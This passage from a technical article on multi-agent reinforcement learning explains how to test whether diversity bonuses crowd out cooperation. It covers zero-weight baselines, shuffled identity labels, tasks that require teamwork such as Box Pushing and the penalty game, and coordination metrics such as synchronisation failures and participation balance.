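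Five runs are often too few. If the bonus has no effect, the zero-weight runs will still score higher in all five paired comparisons 1 time in 32, and in at least four of them 19% of the time. With ten pairs, they will score higher in nine or more only about 1% of the time. Tessera and colleagues used ten runs. Gorsane and colleagues recommend reporting the interquartile mean, which ignores the top and bottom quarters of the scores, with bootstrap confidence intervals. I would also report the individual runs, since that average could leave out the occasional run in which the bonus wrecks training.

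Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026), in *Coordination Matters*, ran a clean experiment of this type, although they penalised clashes instead of rewarding differences. Five agents chose among 12 jobs at different locations. When several agents picked the same job, the nearest one got it and the others lost a turn. They trained three algorithms with and without a penalty of 1 for each agent that lost a turn, using the same budget, random seeds and layouts, and left the penalty out of the final scores. The penalty reduced the rate of clashes by 22.4%, 11.7% and 3.8% for the three algorithms, while task return changed by less than 0.4% in every case.

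### Plot the bonus and the team reward separately

A single curve of total training reward can rise while the team gets worse at its task. Separate curves, with the zero-weight run alongside, are much easier to interpret:

| Bonus during training | Team reward, compared with zero weight | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Higher | The differences help |
| Rises | Lower | Crowding out |
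| Rises | About the same | The differences neither help nor harm |
| Stays near chance | Lower | A noisy reward or a fault elsewhere |
| Near its maximum from the start | Higher or lower | The classifier can identify agents without using their behaviour |

In EOI's original maze experiment, the bonus rose first and the team reward followed, so an early rise in the bonus alone is not a sign of harm. The curves should cover all of training, because a score based on the best policy near the end, like the one in the 2025 benchmark, can miss a team that learns to cooperate and then stops.

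The bonus may also rise because the classifier has improved, even if the agents have not changed. To check, the designer can save the agents at several points in training, record new episodes with each saved team, and train a fresh classifier on each set. Each classifier's accuracy on episodes it was not trained on shows how distinguishable the agents were at that point.

If the curves suggest crowding out, training further with the bonus off can help explain it. The agents need some renewed exploration, and the zero-weight team should get the same extra training. A quick recovery suggests that the bonus had made the wrong behaviour earn more reward. If the team does not improve, the agents may be stuck in behaviour they learned earlier.

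### Use tasks that agents can't do apart

*Box Pushing* is a good test for crowding out because the robots can earn a smaller reward without cooperating. Two robots get 100 for pushing a large box to the goal, which they can only do by pushing side by side. Either robot can get 10 by pushing a small box there alone. If crowding out occurs, the robots should deliver the large box less often than in the zero-weight run, and perhaps the small boxes more often. Papadopoulos and colleagues added this task to their software but didn't report results for it.

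The *penalty game* in Papoudakis and colleagues' benchmark allows a test that needs even less compute. Two agents each choose one of three actions. They get 10 if one picks the first and the other picks the third, and 2 if both pick the second. If both pick the first or both pick the third, they get a penalty of up to 100. Every other combination gives 0.

Now swap the names of agent 2's first and third actions. The agents get 10 for matching and pay the penalty for choosing opposite ends. If they have separate networks and no bonus, the two versions are equally difficult. A bonus for distinguishable actions favours the best choice in the original version and works against it in the swapped one. Crowding out would lower the reward in the swapped version only, while a loss in both would suggest some other fault. (The observations in this game never change, so EOI's classifier would have to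 see the actions instead.)

In larger tasks, it can be hard to tell whether agents need each other. In *Certifying cooperation*, Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts (2026) solved this problem for a grid world with coloured laser beams. A beam kills agents of other colours, but an agent of the same colour can stand in it to let its teammates pass. Their program translates a layout into a logical formula and checks whether the team could finish within a step limit without such help. If the team couldn't, the layout requires cooperation.

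The researchers trained five algorithms and tested them on new layouts. Where teams could finish without cooperating, up to 81% of agents reached an exit on average, and the whole team succeeded in up to 79% of attempts. Where cooperation was necessary, up to 29% of agents got out, but the whole team succeeded in at most 0.4% of attempts. The agents earned rewards for individual exits, so their return could rise without any teamwork.

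A test for crowding out should record full success separately from partial rewards. If a bonus doesn't change partial rewards but lowers the rate of full success, it has harmed cooperation, even though average return may not show it. A team trained with the bonus weight set to zero must sometimes achieve full success, because otherwise the test can't detect a drop.

It also helps to include one task where agents clearly need to separate, such as Spread. A bonus that fails even there, as EOI did, needs debugging before anyone draws conclusions about cooperation.

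### Shuffle the identity labels

The zero-weight run removes all the bonus's effects, including its side effects. An added reward makes training noisier and can change what agents explore. Even random rewards helped in one of Devlin and Kudenko's experiments. Shuffling the labels removes the incentive to be recognisable but keeps some of these side effects.

For EOI, the program would assign the agents' labels at random in each episode, both when it trains the classifier and when it calculates the bonus. It should draw new labels whenever it reuses an episode, or the classifier may memorise the old ones. Using the same shuffle in every episode would achieve nothing, because the classifier would learn that agent 1 is now called agent 3, and the mutual information would stay the same.

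If the team with real labels earns less than both the zero-weight team and the shuffled team, the agents probably pursued the identity reward at the expense of the task. If the shuffled team does just as badly, the cause is more likely noise or a mistake in the code. If real and shuffled labels help equally, the agents benefited from something other than being distinguishable.

This control would be especially useful for CDS, whose observation bonus mixes identity with general exploration. Unlike the original ablations, shuffling the labels for its identity-aware predictor would leave the exploration part in place. CDS's action bonus compares the agents' policies directly and has no labels to shuffle, so the designer would have to switch it off in both runs.

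None of the main studies of these bonuses reports such a control. The closest published example is a check that Tessera and colleagues ran on their measurements of trained teams. They shuffled each agent's actions within each episode, which destroys any coordination but preserves how often the agent takes each action. They counted a measurement as meaningful only if it exceeded the average for the shuffled data. Estimates of mutual information need a baseline like this because, with limited data, they can be positive even when two variables are independent.

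### Measure coordination directly

Team reward also does not always reflect changes in how agents work together. In the job-allocation game, Cardei and colleagues made 276 comparisons between pairs of algorithms. The average returns were within 1% of each other in 121 of these, but in 38 of those 121, one team lost at least twice as many turns to clashes as the other.

They propose measuring four aspects of coordination: how much agents get in each other's way, whether they complete joint work, how they divide it, and how much time they waste. The exact measures depend on the task. For foraging, they count a *failed load* when the agents trying to pick up an item aren't strong enough together. Some failed loads are also *synchronisation failures*, in which enough agents are standing next to the item but not all of them try to load it.

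These two measures can help show how a diversity bonus does harm. If the bonus keeps agents apart, they will try to load food less often, or fail more often because too few of them have arrived. More synchronisation failures would mean that agents still meet but no longer act at the same moment. Either pattern is evidence of crowding out only if the team also collects less food than the zero-weight team.

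*Synchronisation delay* is the time between enough agents arriving at an item and the team collecting it. It covers only collected items, so a bonus could appear to reduce the delay by making the team give up on difficult items.

*Participation balance* measures how evenly agents share the successful work. If p_i is agent i's share of the contributions and N is the number of agents, it is

−Σ p_i ln p_i / ln N

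The balance score equals 1 when all agents contribute equally, and 0.63 when two of three agents do all the work in equal parts. A fall in balance may mean that an agent is standing in a recognisable place and doing nothing. It could also come from a sensible division of labour, so it indicates crowding out only if team reward falls too.

Fewer collisions can be misleading in the same way. In one warehouse with four robots, Cardei and colleagues found that robots trained with MAPPO had 0.16% of their forward moves blocked, compared with 2.3% for those trained with IPPO, a version without the central critic. But the MAPPO team made 0.12 deliveries per episode, while the IPPO team made 2.7. A bonus that sends robots to separate corners could also result in few collisions and few deliveries.

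For tasks without such events to count, Tessera and colleagues measure the mutual information between two agents' simultaneous actions, given what both agents observe. If a bonus lowers both this figure and the rate of successful joint actions, it has probably weakened the agents' coordination. The figure alone isn't enough, because two agents whose observations fully determine their actions score zero however well they work together. Measuring System Neural Diversity on the same episodes can show whether the bonus changed how differently the agents behave.
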